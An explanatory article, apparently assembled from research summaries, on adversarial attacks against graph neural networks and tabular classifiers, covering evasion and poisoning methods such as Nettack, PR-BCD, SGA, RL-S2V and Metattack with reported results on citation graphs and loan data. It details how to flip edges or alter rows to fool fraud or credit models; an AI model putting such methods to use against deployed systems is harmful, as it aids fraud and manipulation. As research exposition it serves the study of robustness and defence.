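# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks and tabular models

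## What are graph and tabular classifiers, and what counts as an attack on them?

A graph neural network is a machine learning model for data that comes as a network, such as papers that cite each other, accounts linked as friends, or proteins that interact. A tabular model works on data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or records of network traffic. Both often serve as classifiers, sorting each node or row into one of a few classes. A small, deliberate change to the data can cause either kind of model to misclassify.

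People have reasons to make such changes. Spammers plant false information in social networks and fraudsters manipulate online reviews, as Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), the first study of such attacks on graph neural networks. Loan applicants supply some of the data about themselves, and Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, study what happens when they distort it to get a better decision. Errors can also arise without an attacker. Günnemann (2022), in a chapter of *Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges, so a biologist may want to know the worst case even if no one has tampered with the data.

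### A citation network

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes the standard example, Cora, as a collection of 2,708 scientific papers, each of which belongs to one of seven subfields of AI. The papers are the nodes, and the 5,429 citation links between them are the edges. The adjacency matrix, A, has one row and one column per node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, X, holds the features of each node. For a Cora paper, these are 1,433 numbers that record which words from a fixed vocabulary the paper contains.

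Node classification is the task of predicting a class for each node of one graph when only some nodes have known labels. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained their model on the labels of just 20 papers per subfield, 140 in all, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, computes each node's representation from a weighted average over the node and its neighbors, layer by layer. With two layers it fits on one line:

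Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. X is the feature matrix. W⁽⁰⁾ is a matrix of learned weights that turns each paper's 1,433 word features into 16 numbers. Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. First, every node gets an edge to itself, so that its own features are included. Then each entry is divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, including the one to itself. Multiplying by Â therefore replaces each paper's numbers with a weighted mixture of its own and its neighbors'. For a paper with three citation links, and so degree 4, its own numbers get a weight of 1/4, while those of a neighbor with degree 100 get a weight of 1/20. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer mixes over neighbors again, W⁽¹⁾ turns the 16 numbers into seven,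 one per subfield, and softmax makes the seven positive and scales them to add up to one. Each row of Z then holds one paper's class probabilities. Training adjusts the two weight matrices until the labeled papers get a high probability for their true class.

Since the mixing happens twice, a prediction draws on the features of papers up to two links away. Accuracy depends heavily on these links, which makes them worth attacking. Kipf and Welling report 81.5% accuracy on Cora, and 55.1% for a version without neighbor mixing, which uses only each paper's own words.

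The links help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. For example, a paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks. In a heterophilic graph, most linked nodes belong to different classes, so averaging over neighbors is less likely to help. Earlier methods built homophily into the training objective as an explicit penalty. Kipf and Welling wanted to depend on it less, but a GCN still averages over neighbors. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) classifies the citation graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as homophilous and uses Squirrel and Chameleon as its heterophilic cases.

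Kipf and Welling's model was trained with access to the words and links of all 2,708 papers, including the test papers, but not the test papers' labels. This is transductive learning, in which the test nodes are present during training. In inductive learning, the model must classify nodes added after training, such as new accounts on a social network. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec's *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) introduced GraphSAGE, a model for inductive learning, and tested it on data that included Reddit posts absent from training. According to *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020), a GCN can also work inductively, although Kipf and Welling introduced it for transductive learning.

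### A loan application

For tables, a common example uses data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, prepared a dataset in which each row is a credit request, with columns such as the loan amount, interest rate, term and monthly installment. The classifier computes a score for each row and compares it with a threshold to classify the request as accepted or rejected. Many kinds of model can do this. Simonetto and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). Both reached an AUROC of 0.72, meaning that given one request from each class, they rank the two correctly about 72% of the time, so they make many mistakes even without an attack.

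The tabular model scores each loan request on its own, with no adjacency matrix, and the dependencies are between columns. Amount, rate and term together determine the installment, so a row in which only the installment has changed describes a loan that cannot exist. Rules of this kind are called feasibility constraints.

### What an attacker changes, when, and with what knowledge

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The usual definition, which Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, trace to work on images, takes an input x with true class y and a classifier f, and calls x′ adversarial if

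f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where the second condition keeps the distance between the two inputs below a small number ε. As an illustration they imagine a fraud detector that catches a transaction of 100 euros and lets it through at 101.

The budget ε limits how much an attacker may change. For a table, it usually limits the distance between the original row and the changed one. For a graph, it usually limits the number of changes. Zügner and colleagues count the changed feature entries and the inserted or deleted edges, and cap the total at Δ. A single limit for the whole graph can be very loose. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a citation graph whose nodes have 5.68 links on average, allows 798 changes, enough to replace the entire neighborhood of many nodes. They therefore add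 a limit for each node.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. A poisoning attack changes the training data before the model learns from it, which corrupts the model's weights. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to work out what the model would learn from each candidate change.

In the transductive setting, the test nodes are already present during training, so only the attacker's edits are new at test time. Gosch and colleagues show that this makes evasion trivial to defend against. The defender can keep a copy of the clean graph and use it for every prediction, which gives perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy. This doesn't make the model itself robust, yet many evaluations use this setting. Zügner and colleagues had concluded in 2018 that attacks on transductive learning should be poisoning attacks, where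 the model is retrained on the altered graph. Evasion makes more sense in the inductive setting, where the data changes anyway and the attacker can hide edits among legitimate changes.

The term "targeted attack" describes different goals in work on graphs and in work on images and tables. For graphs, a targeted attack aims to change the prediction for one chosen node (or each of a few), while a global attack aims to lower accuracy over a whole set of nodes with one altered graph. For images and tables, a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, and an untargeted attack for any wrong class. Günnemann therefore prefers "local" to "targeted" for graphs, but others, including Ngo and colleagues, still use the older term.

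An attacker's knowledge matters as much as his goal. In a white-box attack, he knows everything, including the model's weights. In a black-box attack, he can't see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and definitions vary. Ngo and colleagues define the gray-box attacker as having the training data and labels but not the model. He can then train a surrogate model, compute the attack on it, and apply the result to the real model, which is called a transfer attack. Gray-box and black-box attacks are closer to what a fraudster could do. Günnemann argues for judging defenses in the white-box setting, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less.

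### Projected gradient descent

Much of the work on both graphs and tables adapts a single method from image research, projected gradient descent or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a rule that the attacker applies over and over:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

The loss L is a number that grows as the output of the model with weights θ gets further from the true class y. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each number in the input, the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. The attacker moves every number by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls the result back to the nearest point within the budget, and the next round starts from there. When Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses were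 very close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. The conjecture is based on experiments on images and assumes that the attacker can take small steps in any direction.

### Where graphs and tables part from images

An attacker can't change a graph's edges by small amounts, because each edge either exists or doesn't. Trying every combination of changes is also infeasible. The Cora citation graph has about 3.7 million pairs of papers that an attacker could link or unlink, and there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose ten of them. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapts projected gradient descent (PGD) to this problem by letting each flip, meaning the addition or removal of an edge, take any value between 0 and 1. The attack runs PGD on these fractions while keeping their sum within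 the budget. It then treats the fractions as probabilities, draws several sets of whole flips at random, and keeps the most damaging set that the budget allows.

Tables often mix numeric and categorical columns. An attacker can change an income by a cent but can change a category only by replacing it with another, and the columns must stay consistent with one another. When Simonetto and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on their loan data in 2021, it fooled the neural network on 22.2% of the requests, but none of the altered rows satisfied the constraints. Later versions of PGD add a penalty for violating constraints and a step that repairs the row. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) develops one of these versions, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to large pretrained models for tables.

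If a model scores each row separately, an evasion attacker has to change the row he wants misclassified. In a graph, he can leave the target node untouched and change other nodes instead. Zügner and colleagues describe a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and edits them to change the prediction for another account that he does not control. Their attack, Nettack, covers this case. This can work because, in the GCN formula, a neighbor's features enter the average directly, and a new edge on the neighbor raises its degree, which reduces the weight of all its existing links. It was not obvious beforehand that dependence on neighbors would favor the attacker. Zügner and colleagues also considered that a prediction based jointly on many nodes might be harder to shift than one based on a single node.

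A "small" change is harder to define for graphs than for images. For images, Mądry and colleagues choose the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. If two images look the same to a person, they should get the same label, so a model that classifies them differently has made a mistake. But nobody can look at a graph of thousands of nodes and notice ten new edges. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues doubted that limiting the number of changes was enough, and also required the altered graph to keep roughly the same degree distribution.

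A person can easily read a row of a table, but the distance between two rows is a poor guide to how much their meaning differs. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column differs, the smallest possible change to a categorical feature, yet a lender would be right to reject the second application. An attack should not count that rejection as a success, because the model's decision is correct.

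## How does an attacker change a node's predicted class by flipping edges?

A GCN classifies a node partly by averaging over its neighbors, so an attacker who can add neighbors can move the average. A simplified model with plain averaging shows how few he needs. Suppose each node has a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the model classifies a target by the average of its own score and its neighbors' scores. The target and its two neighbors score +1 each, and the attacker links the target to nodes that score −2. After k new links the average is

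(3 − 2k) / (3 + k)

The first link lowers the average score from 1 to 1/4. The second lowers it to −1/5, so the target changes class even though its own score is still +1.

A target with 30 original neighbors takes many more added links to flip. Its average after k links is (31 − 2k) / (31 + k), which first turns negative at k = 16. With these scores, the attacker always needs more than half as many links as there were original scores, so nodes of low degree are the easiest to flip. For this reason, attacks on single nodes usually get a budget that depends on the target's degree.

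Deleting links would not change the predicted class in this example, because every remaining score would be +1. In real graphs, some neighbors already have scores that favor the wrong class, and deleting the links to the others can be enough to change the prediction. Still, an attacker can delete only existing links but can add a link to almost any node in the graph.

A GCN gives more weight to neighbors with fewer links, which an attacker can exploit. A paper with three citation links has degree 4, counting its link to itself. Adding a fourth citation link raises its degree to 5, so its own features get a weight of 1/5. If the new neighbor had only one citation link before, its degree rises from 2 to 3 and its features get a weight of 1/√15, or about 0.26, which is more than the paper's own features get. A new neighbor whose degree rises from 100 to 101 would get only about 0.04. Other things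 being equal, the attacker does best by linking the paper to poorly connected nodes that clearly belong to the wrong class.

### Nettack

If the defender trains the model on the altered graph, the effect of flipping an edge depends on weights that don't exist yet. In Nettack, Zügner and colleagues therefore train a surrogate model once, on the clean graph, and keep its weights fixed while they search for edges to flip.

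Their surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. The two weight matrices then collapse into a single matrix W, and the class scores before the softmax are

Â² · X · W

The entry of Â² in row v and column u gives the weight of node u's features in the score of node v, added up over all paths of two steps (a step can also stay in place). For a target v with original class c₀, Nettack tries to raise the margin loss

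L = max over c ≠ c₀ of [Â²XW]ᵥ,c − [Â²XW]ᵥ,c₀

This is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the original class. It is negative while the surrogate still assigns the original class and becomes positive when the prediction flips.

Nettack searches greedily. It lists the permitted edge flips and feature changes, leaving out those that fail its two tests for unnoticeability, and computes the loss each would produce. It makes the single change with the highest loss, then repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget runs out. This search can miss two changes that only work well together, but it is fast. Flipping an edge doesn't change XW, so only the target's row of Â² has to be updated, and Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time.

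The calculation is even simpler for features. The effect of switching on a word in node u is u's weight in the target's score multiplied by how much more the word counts toward the wrong class than toward the original one.

Nettack can make a direct attack, which changes the target's own links and features, or an influencer attack, which changes only other nodes. For influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues picked five random neighbors of the target. If one of these neighbors cites papers from the wrong class, for example, the model's second layer can pass those papers' features on to the target.

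For the experiments, they chose 40 target nodes in each of five random splits of the data, using only nodes that the surrogate classified correctly. These were the ten with the widest margin, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 chosen at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus two. After each attack, they trained a normal GCN on the altered graph and recorded the share of targets it still classified correctly. Polblogs, the third dataset, is a network of political blogs.

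| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient baseline, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random edges, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

In 2018 the drop from 0.90 to 0.01 showed that a standard GCN had almost no resistance to a well-informed attacker. But the budget was generous. It let the attacker give a target more new links than it already had, and in the averaging example about half as many are enough. The random baseline was also partly informed, since it linked the target only to nodes of a different class. On Cora-ML it did slightly more damage than the influencer attack because it could change the target's own edges.

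The influencer attack barely worked on Polblogs, where nodes have about 27 links on average, compared with fewer than six on Cora-ML. The number of links mattered less for direct attacks, which were allowed more changes when the target had more links. Nettack left 0.3% of targets with one to five links correctly classified, and 5% of those with more than 100 links.

The attacker did not need to know the victim model. The same altered graphs cut accuracy on the Cora-ML targets from 0.84 to 0.17 for Column Network, another graph model, and from 0.82 to 0.02 for DeepWalk, which learns from the links alone. The attacker did not need the whole graph either. Direct attacks still did significant damage when Nettack had access to only the 10% of nodes closest to the target, while influencer attacks needed about 75% of nodes.

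### Fast gradient attacks

Nettack computes the exact effect of each flip on its surrogate. The fast gradient attack, proposed by Jinyin Chen and colleagues in 2018, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the loss. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar attack, GradArgmax. It gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each coefficient. The derivative exists even for pairs without an edge. Starting with the derivatives of largest magnitude, the attacker adds an edge where the derivative is positive and deletes one where it is negative, until he reaches his budget.

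A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but adding an edge changes its weight from 0 to 1, so the derivative can mispredict the effect. In the averaging example, if the first new link could have any weight w between 0 and 1, the average would be (3 − 2w) / (3 + w), whose slope at w = 0 is −1. At that slope, a whole link would lower the average from 1 to 0, but it actually lowers it to 1/4. An attacker who computed the slopes once and added two links would expect an average of −1 but get −1/5.

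The errors vary from edge to edge, so they can change the ranking. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. They attribute the weaker results of their gradient baseline to this mismatch. On Cora-ML the gap was small, with 3% of targets still classified correctly after the gradient attack and 1% after Nettack. On Polblogs the gradient attack did worse than choosing edges at random.

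Recomputing the gradient after every flip removes part of the error, but storage is still a problem. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* that if GradArgmax saves memory by storing only the existing edges, it has no gradients for missing ones, so it can only delete edges, not add them.

### Relaxed edges and attacks on many nodes

Xu and colleagues handle the jump from 0 to 1 by allowing fractional flips during the search. The attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, rather than using a single gradient to estimate the effect of a whole flip.

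To project the fractions back within the budget, the attacker subtracts the same number μ from each one, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. He finds the μ that makes the total equal the budget by repeatedly halving an interval. For example, if three possible flips have fractions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 and the budget is one flip, then μ is 0.3 and the new fractions are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Because the flips share one budget, a flip whose fraction the gradient stops increasing gradually loses its share to the others.

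Xu and colleagues used this for a global attack on a GCN whose weights stayed fixed. They ran 200 rounds in their convergence test and drew 20 random sets of whole flips at the end. Changing 5% of Cora's edges raised the error rate on 1,000 test papers from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy gradient attack reached 25.2%, while DICE, a simple rule that deletes links within classes and adds links between them, reached only 18.9%.

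Nettack gets a fresh budget for each target, while a global attacker has to choose which nodes to use a shared budget on, so a rise of ten points is not directly comparable to Nettack's near-total success. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual loss function leads a global attacker to choose the wrong nodes. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, keeps growing as the prediction for an already misclassified node gets worse, so an attacker who maximizes its average over all nodes can use much of the budget on such nodes. In some of the paper's runs, the loss rose throughout the attack while accuracy hardly fell.

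One fix is to count only the nodes that are still classified correctly. This roughly doubled the drop in accuracy for a greedy attack on the Pubmed citation graph, but it hardly helped with projected gradient descent, because the flips compete with each other. Once a node is misclassified, the gradient stops increasing the weights of the flips that caused it, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from them. These weights shrink until the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats.

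Geisler and colleagues instead use the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, tanh(max over c ≠ c* of z_c − z_c*), where z are the scores before the softmax and c* is the true class. This function is steepest when the two scores are equal and flattens on both sides. It therefore directs the budget to nodes near the decision boundary, and it still increases as they move a safe distance past it.

### Attacking graphs with millions of nodes

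Projected gradient descent stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The full adjacency matrix for Pubmed's 19,717 papers takes 1.56 GB, and an attack that works on the full matrix needs around 20 GB. For a citation graph of 169,000 arXiv papers, the matrix alone would take 115 GB. For Papers100M, with 111 million nodes, it would take 49 million GB, although a list of the graph's edges fits into 32 GB.

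Geisler and colleagues avoid the full matrix with projected randomized block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD. The attacker draws a random block of b possible flips and ignores all others. He computes gradients for the block, updates its fractions and projects them back to the budget as before. Then he replaces the flips whose fraction has dropped to zero with new random ones. If more than half of the block is still above zero, he replaces the half with the smallest fractions. After a set number of rounds he stops replacing flips, fine-tunes the remaining fractions, and uses them to sample which edges to flip. The attack's memory use, beyond the model's own, grows with b rather than with the square of the number of nodes.

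On a large graph, this search covers only a small fraction of the possible flips. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) uses PR-BCD on the arXiv graph with blocks of one million flips and 200 rounds of search. Even if every round used a new block, the attack would cover 200 million of about 14 billion pairs, or 1.4%. It can still work because the attacker needs only good edges, not the best ones, and there are usually many nodes of the wrong class to choose from. Geisler and colleagues found that block size made little difference on small graphs. It mattered more on larger graphs, but extra rounds could make up for small blocks.

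PR-BCD saved memory with little or no loss of attack strength. On Cora-ML, with changes to 10% of the edges, the accuracy of a standard GCN fell from 82.7% to 66.2% under ordinary projected gradient descent and to 64.5% under PR-BCD. A greedy version, GR-BCD, directly flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block, and it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges with PR-BCD pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores the graph.

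PR-BCD can also attack a single node. On Cora-ML it was slightly stronger than Nettack for every model and budget that Geisler and colleagues tried. They attribute this to Nettack's use of a linear surrogate, whereas PR-BCD uses the gradients of the real model. Unlike Nettack, PR-BCD therefore needs access to that model.

The attack on Papers100M targeted PPRGo, a model built for very large graphs that replaces repeated averaging with one weighted average over a node's most relevant neighbors. With a budget of edge flips equal to a quarter of the target's links, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. It fit on an 11 GB graphics card, whereas a traditional attack would have needed about an exabyte (a billion GB) of memory, by extrapolation.

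None of these searches is exhaustive, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a prediction is safe. The accuracy left after PR-BCD is an upper limit on what would remain after the best possible attack.

### Searching only near the target

An attacker with a single target can also save memory by ignoring most of the graph, since a two-layer GCN classifies a node using only information from nodes within two links of it. The simplified gradient-based attack (SGA) by Li and colleagues extracts this part of the graph around the target and computes gradients only there. Its surrogate is the same kind of linear model that Nettack uses.

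That alone would leave out most of the nodes the attacker might want to link to the target. SGA therefore also considers nodes from the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target. It keeps only those with the largest gradients, up to the number of links the budget allows. It then flips one edge at a time, recomputing the gradients after each flip. When a new link brings more nodes within range of the target, SGA adds their edges to the search.

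Li and colleagues also found that gradients vanished because their surrogate often gave the predicted class a probability of almost 1 and the runner-up almost 0. They divided all scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax to make the probabilities less extreme. This helps because computers round very small probabilities to zero. In exact arithmetic it would not change the ranking of the edges, because the difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between the two scores, divided by the constant.

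On Pubmed, Li and colleagues report speedups for SGA over Nettack of up to 1,976 times for direct attacks and 5,753 times for influencer attacks. But SGA succeeded less often than PR-BCD in a comparison by Geisler and colleagues, who developed PR-BCD and so had an interest in the result. They gave both attacks a budget of a quarter of the target's links on the arXiv graph and kept the victim's weights fixed. Against a GCN, PR-BCD succeeded on 92% of targets and SGA on 58%. Against a linear model like SGA's surrogate, PR-BCD succeeded on 91% and SGA on 83%. Most of SGA's shortfall against the GCN therefore seems to come from the mismatch between surrogate and victim, and less from its smaller search area.

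The gap nearly disappeared on the much smaller Cora-ML graph with the same relative budget. Against a fixed GCN, SGA reached 36% and PR-BCD reached 38%. When the GCN was retrained on the altered graph, SGA reached 47% and PR-BCD reached 46%.

### Learning to attack from predictions alone

All the attacks so far need either gradients or labeled data to train a surrogate. Dai and colleagues consider an attacker who can only submit graphs and see the predicted class. Their attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. Each action adds or deletes one edge. After a fixed number of edits, the attacker queries the victim model, and the reward is +1 if the prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right. There is no reward before then, so the program has to learn which early edits tend to lead to a wrong prediction.

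Dai and colleagues' program chooses which edges to flip using Q-learning, which estimates the final reward to expect from each possible action in the current graph. Scoring every possible edge would be slow, so the program picks one end of the edge and then the other. For a graph the size of Cora, this reduces the number of scores per edit from about 3.7 million to about 5,400. A separate graph neural network, trained across many targets at once, produces the estimates. After training, the attacker can apply it to new targets without querying the victim model about them, which matters if a service limits or monitors queries.

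Zügner and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues restricted their node attacks to deleting edges. Geisler and colleagues add that the largest test, on a financial transaction graph with 2.5 million nodes, allowed only one deletion. Allowing only deletions seems a serious restriction because, in the averaging example, a target whose neighbors all support the right class will still be classified correctly after any deletion.

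RL-S2V also attacks models that classify whole graphs, for example to predict a molecule's function. These models combine the representations of all nodes into one and predict a single class from it. The attack is nearly the same, but the program summarizes the entire graph instead of the target's surroundings. The test graphs are new to the model, so the defender has no clean copy to use instead.

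Whole-graph attacks got less attention in this early work than node attacks did. *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) says Dai and colleagues treated them as an afterthought. ReWatt, a later attack also based on reinforcement learning, was designed for this task. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), ReWatt outperformed RL-S2V, and ReWatt's developers attributed this partly to a better balance between added and removed edges. The survey also notes that randomly rewiring edges can cause substantial errors, so a learned attack should at least be compared with random changes.

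### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

GOttack, presented by Alom and colleagues in 2025, is one of the newer attacks. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) groups it with attacks that use the graph's shape as an additional signal when scoring changes. The paper's own attack, SepAttack, changes only features, so its results don't show which edge attack is now the strongest.

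Attacks that change only features give a sense of how much harder an attacker's job is without edges. On Cora, with five feature changes per target, SepAttack flipped 23.0% of predictions and Nettack, limited to features, flipped 19.5%. Zügner and colleagues had likewise found that edge changes moved their surrogate's loss more than feature changes did. SepAttack's main advantage is speed, at about 5 milliseconds per target compared with 352 for Nettack. For a single target, SepAttack multiplies a node's influence on the target by how strongly a word supports the wrong class. Nettack scores features with the same product, so SepAttack's higher success rate probably has another cause, perhaps Nettack's rule against unlikely combinations of words.

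In comparisons from 2021, PR-BCD performed best among edge attacks on a single node when the attacker had the real model, and its greedy version performed best in the global attack on Cora-ML. Both results come from the group that developed the two methods. These rankings can change with the victim model, the budget and the effort put into tuning each attack, which is one reason Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark re-evaluates published attacks.

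## How can changing the graph before training damage the whole model?

A global poisoning attack aims to make a model misclassify as many nodes as possible once the defender has trained it on the altered graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat this as an optimization problem with two levels, one inside the other:

max over Ĝ in Φ(G) of L_atk( f_θ*(Ĝ) ), where θ* = argmin over θ of L_train( f_θ(Ĝ) )

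In the inner level, the defender trains the model to find the weights θ* with the lowest training loss on the altered graph Ĝ. In the outer level, the attacker chooses Ĝ from Φ(G), the set of allowed alterations of the original graph G. The attacker can flip only a fixed number of edges, and may not leave a node without edges or noticeably change the degree distribution. The attack loss L_atk grows as the trained model makes more mistakes.

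Solving this exactly takes far too much computation. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, so an attacker would have to train 3.9 million models to measure the exact effect of every possible flip before making the first change. Nettack's fixed surrogate avoids this retraining but doesn't account for how a flip changes what the model learns.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts a·w for a node, where a is the weight of an edge (1 if the edge exists, 0 if not). The right answer is 1, and the training loss is ½(aw − 1)². Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5. The slope of the loss there is −a, so the trained weight is 0.5a and the trained model predicts 0.5a². If the attacker cares about this same node, his loss is

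½(0.5a² − 1)²

At a = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the edge strength a is −0.5. Holding the trained weight fixed at 0.5 instead gives a loss of ½(0.5a − 1)², whose derivative is only −0.25. Both derivatives are negative, so weakening the edge would raise the loss, but the second calculation gives only half the effect. The model uses the edge in both training and prediction, and holding the weight fixed leaves out the edge's effect on training.

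The omission is worse if the model trains on one node and the attacker targets another. Let a be the edge weight for the training node and b the edge weight for the test node, both equal to 1. The trained weight is still 0.5a, and the prediction for the test node is 0.5ab. If the trained weight is held fixed, the test loss has zero derivative with respect to a, so the attacker would never change that edge. But deleting the edge makes the trained weight zero and raises the test loss from 0.125 to 0.5.

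### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann's attack, known as Metattack, computes the full derivative for a graph neural network. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that someone fixes before training, like the step size. Each training step has the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L_train( f_θₜ(A) )

so the weights after every step depend on A, both directly and through the weights before them. Metattack writes out all T steps as one long calculation, which is called unrolling, and differentiates through it back to the first step. The result is the meta-gradient:

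∇ᵐᵉᵗᵃ = ∂L_atk/∂A + ∂L_atk/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA

The first term is an edge's effect on the finished model's predictions, and the second is the edge's effect on the weights. Each term was −0.25 in the first example above.

The attack flips one edge at a time. It trains a surrogate from random starting weights on the current graph, using the same linearized GCN as Nettack and 100 steps of gradient descent, and computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes. Each pair (u, v) then gets the score

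S(u, v) = ∇ᵐᵉᵗᵃ_uv · (1 − 2a_uv)

For an unlinked pair, a_uv is 0 and the score equals the gradient. For a linked pair, the gradient is multiplied by −1 because the attacker can only lower a_uv from 1 to 0. An existing edge with a gradient of −0.5 scores +0.5 and is a good candidate for deletion. Metattack flips the permitted pair with the highest score, retrains the surrogate on the new graph, and repeats these steps until it has used up the budget.

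The attacker wants errors on the unlabeled nodes but doesn't know their labels. One option is to raise the loss on the labeled nodes, since a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere too. However, an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still do badly on other nodes. Zügner and Günnemann's other option, self-training, is usually stronger. The attacker trains a model on the clean graph and uses its predictions as labels for the unlabeled nodes, but only to compute the attack loss. Using the true labels instead made little consistent difference. With 5% of edges changed, it strengthened the attack on Polblogs and slightly weakened it on Cora-ML.

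### How much damage it does

Zügner and Günnemann labeled 10% of the nodes and measured errors on the rest. They trained the victim, an ordinary GCN, on the poisoned graph. The table gives its misclassification rate in percent. All rows except the last use the self-training version of Metattack.

| Edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 17.0 | 29.2 | 11.4 |
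| 5% | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |
| 10%, chosen by DICE | 19.5 | 29.7 | 14.4 |

A budget of 1% hardly mattered on the two citation graphs. At 10%, the error rate on Cora-ML doubled.

DICE did much less damage than Metattack, even though it knew every true label. On Cora-ML, 71% of Metattack's changes added an edge between nodes of different classes, and 15% deleted an edge between nodes of the same class. DICE makes the same two kinds of change but chooses the edges at random. The choice of edges must therefore matter a great deal, but Zügner and Günnemann could not say what distinguishes the destructive ones. They found only that Metattack had a slight tendency to connect nodes that were far apart and had few edges.

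Poisoning the graph before training mostly damages the weights the model learns. On Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the clean graph reached 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on a poisoned version with 25% of the edges changed. A GCN trained on the poisoned version reached only 52%, even when tested on the clean graph. A defender who discovers the tampering after training therefore has to retrain the model as well as restore the edges.

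Metattack was less effective when it had less information. With access to only 30% of the nodes and 10% changes, it raised the GCN's error rate to 21.2% on Cora-ML but left it almost unchanged on Citeseer, at 28.7%. The attack also transferred unevenly to other models. On Citeseer, Metattack with 10% changes raised the error rate of a DeepWalk-based classifier from 34.8% to 36.0%, while DICE raised it to 41.2%.

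### Worse than ignoring the graph?

Zügner and Günnemann also claim that poisoning can make a GCN worse than a model that ignores the links. They support this with a plot for Citeseer, where changing 5% of the links pushes the GCN below a logistic regression that uses only the papers' words. The attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points there, so its original lead over the logistic regression must have been smaller than that. In Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, which used fewer labels, the GCN led a model that ignores the links by 26 points, so an attacker would need to do far more damage to erase that lead.

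On Polblogs, however, the attacked GCN still did much better than a model that ignores the links. The nodes have no features, so such a model can only guess between two classes and will be wrong about half the time. The GCN was wrong 26.1% of the time after 10% changes. The DeepWalk classifier did worse than guessing, with an error rate of 59.0% after 5% changes.

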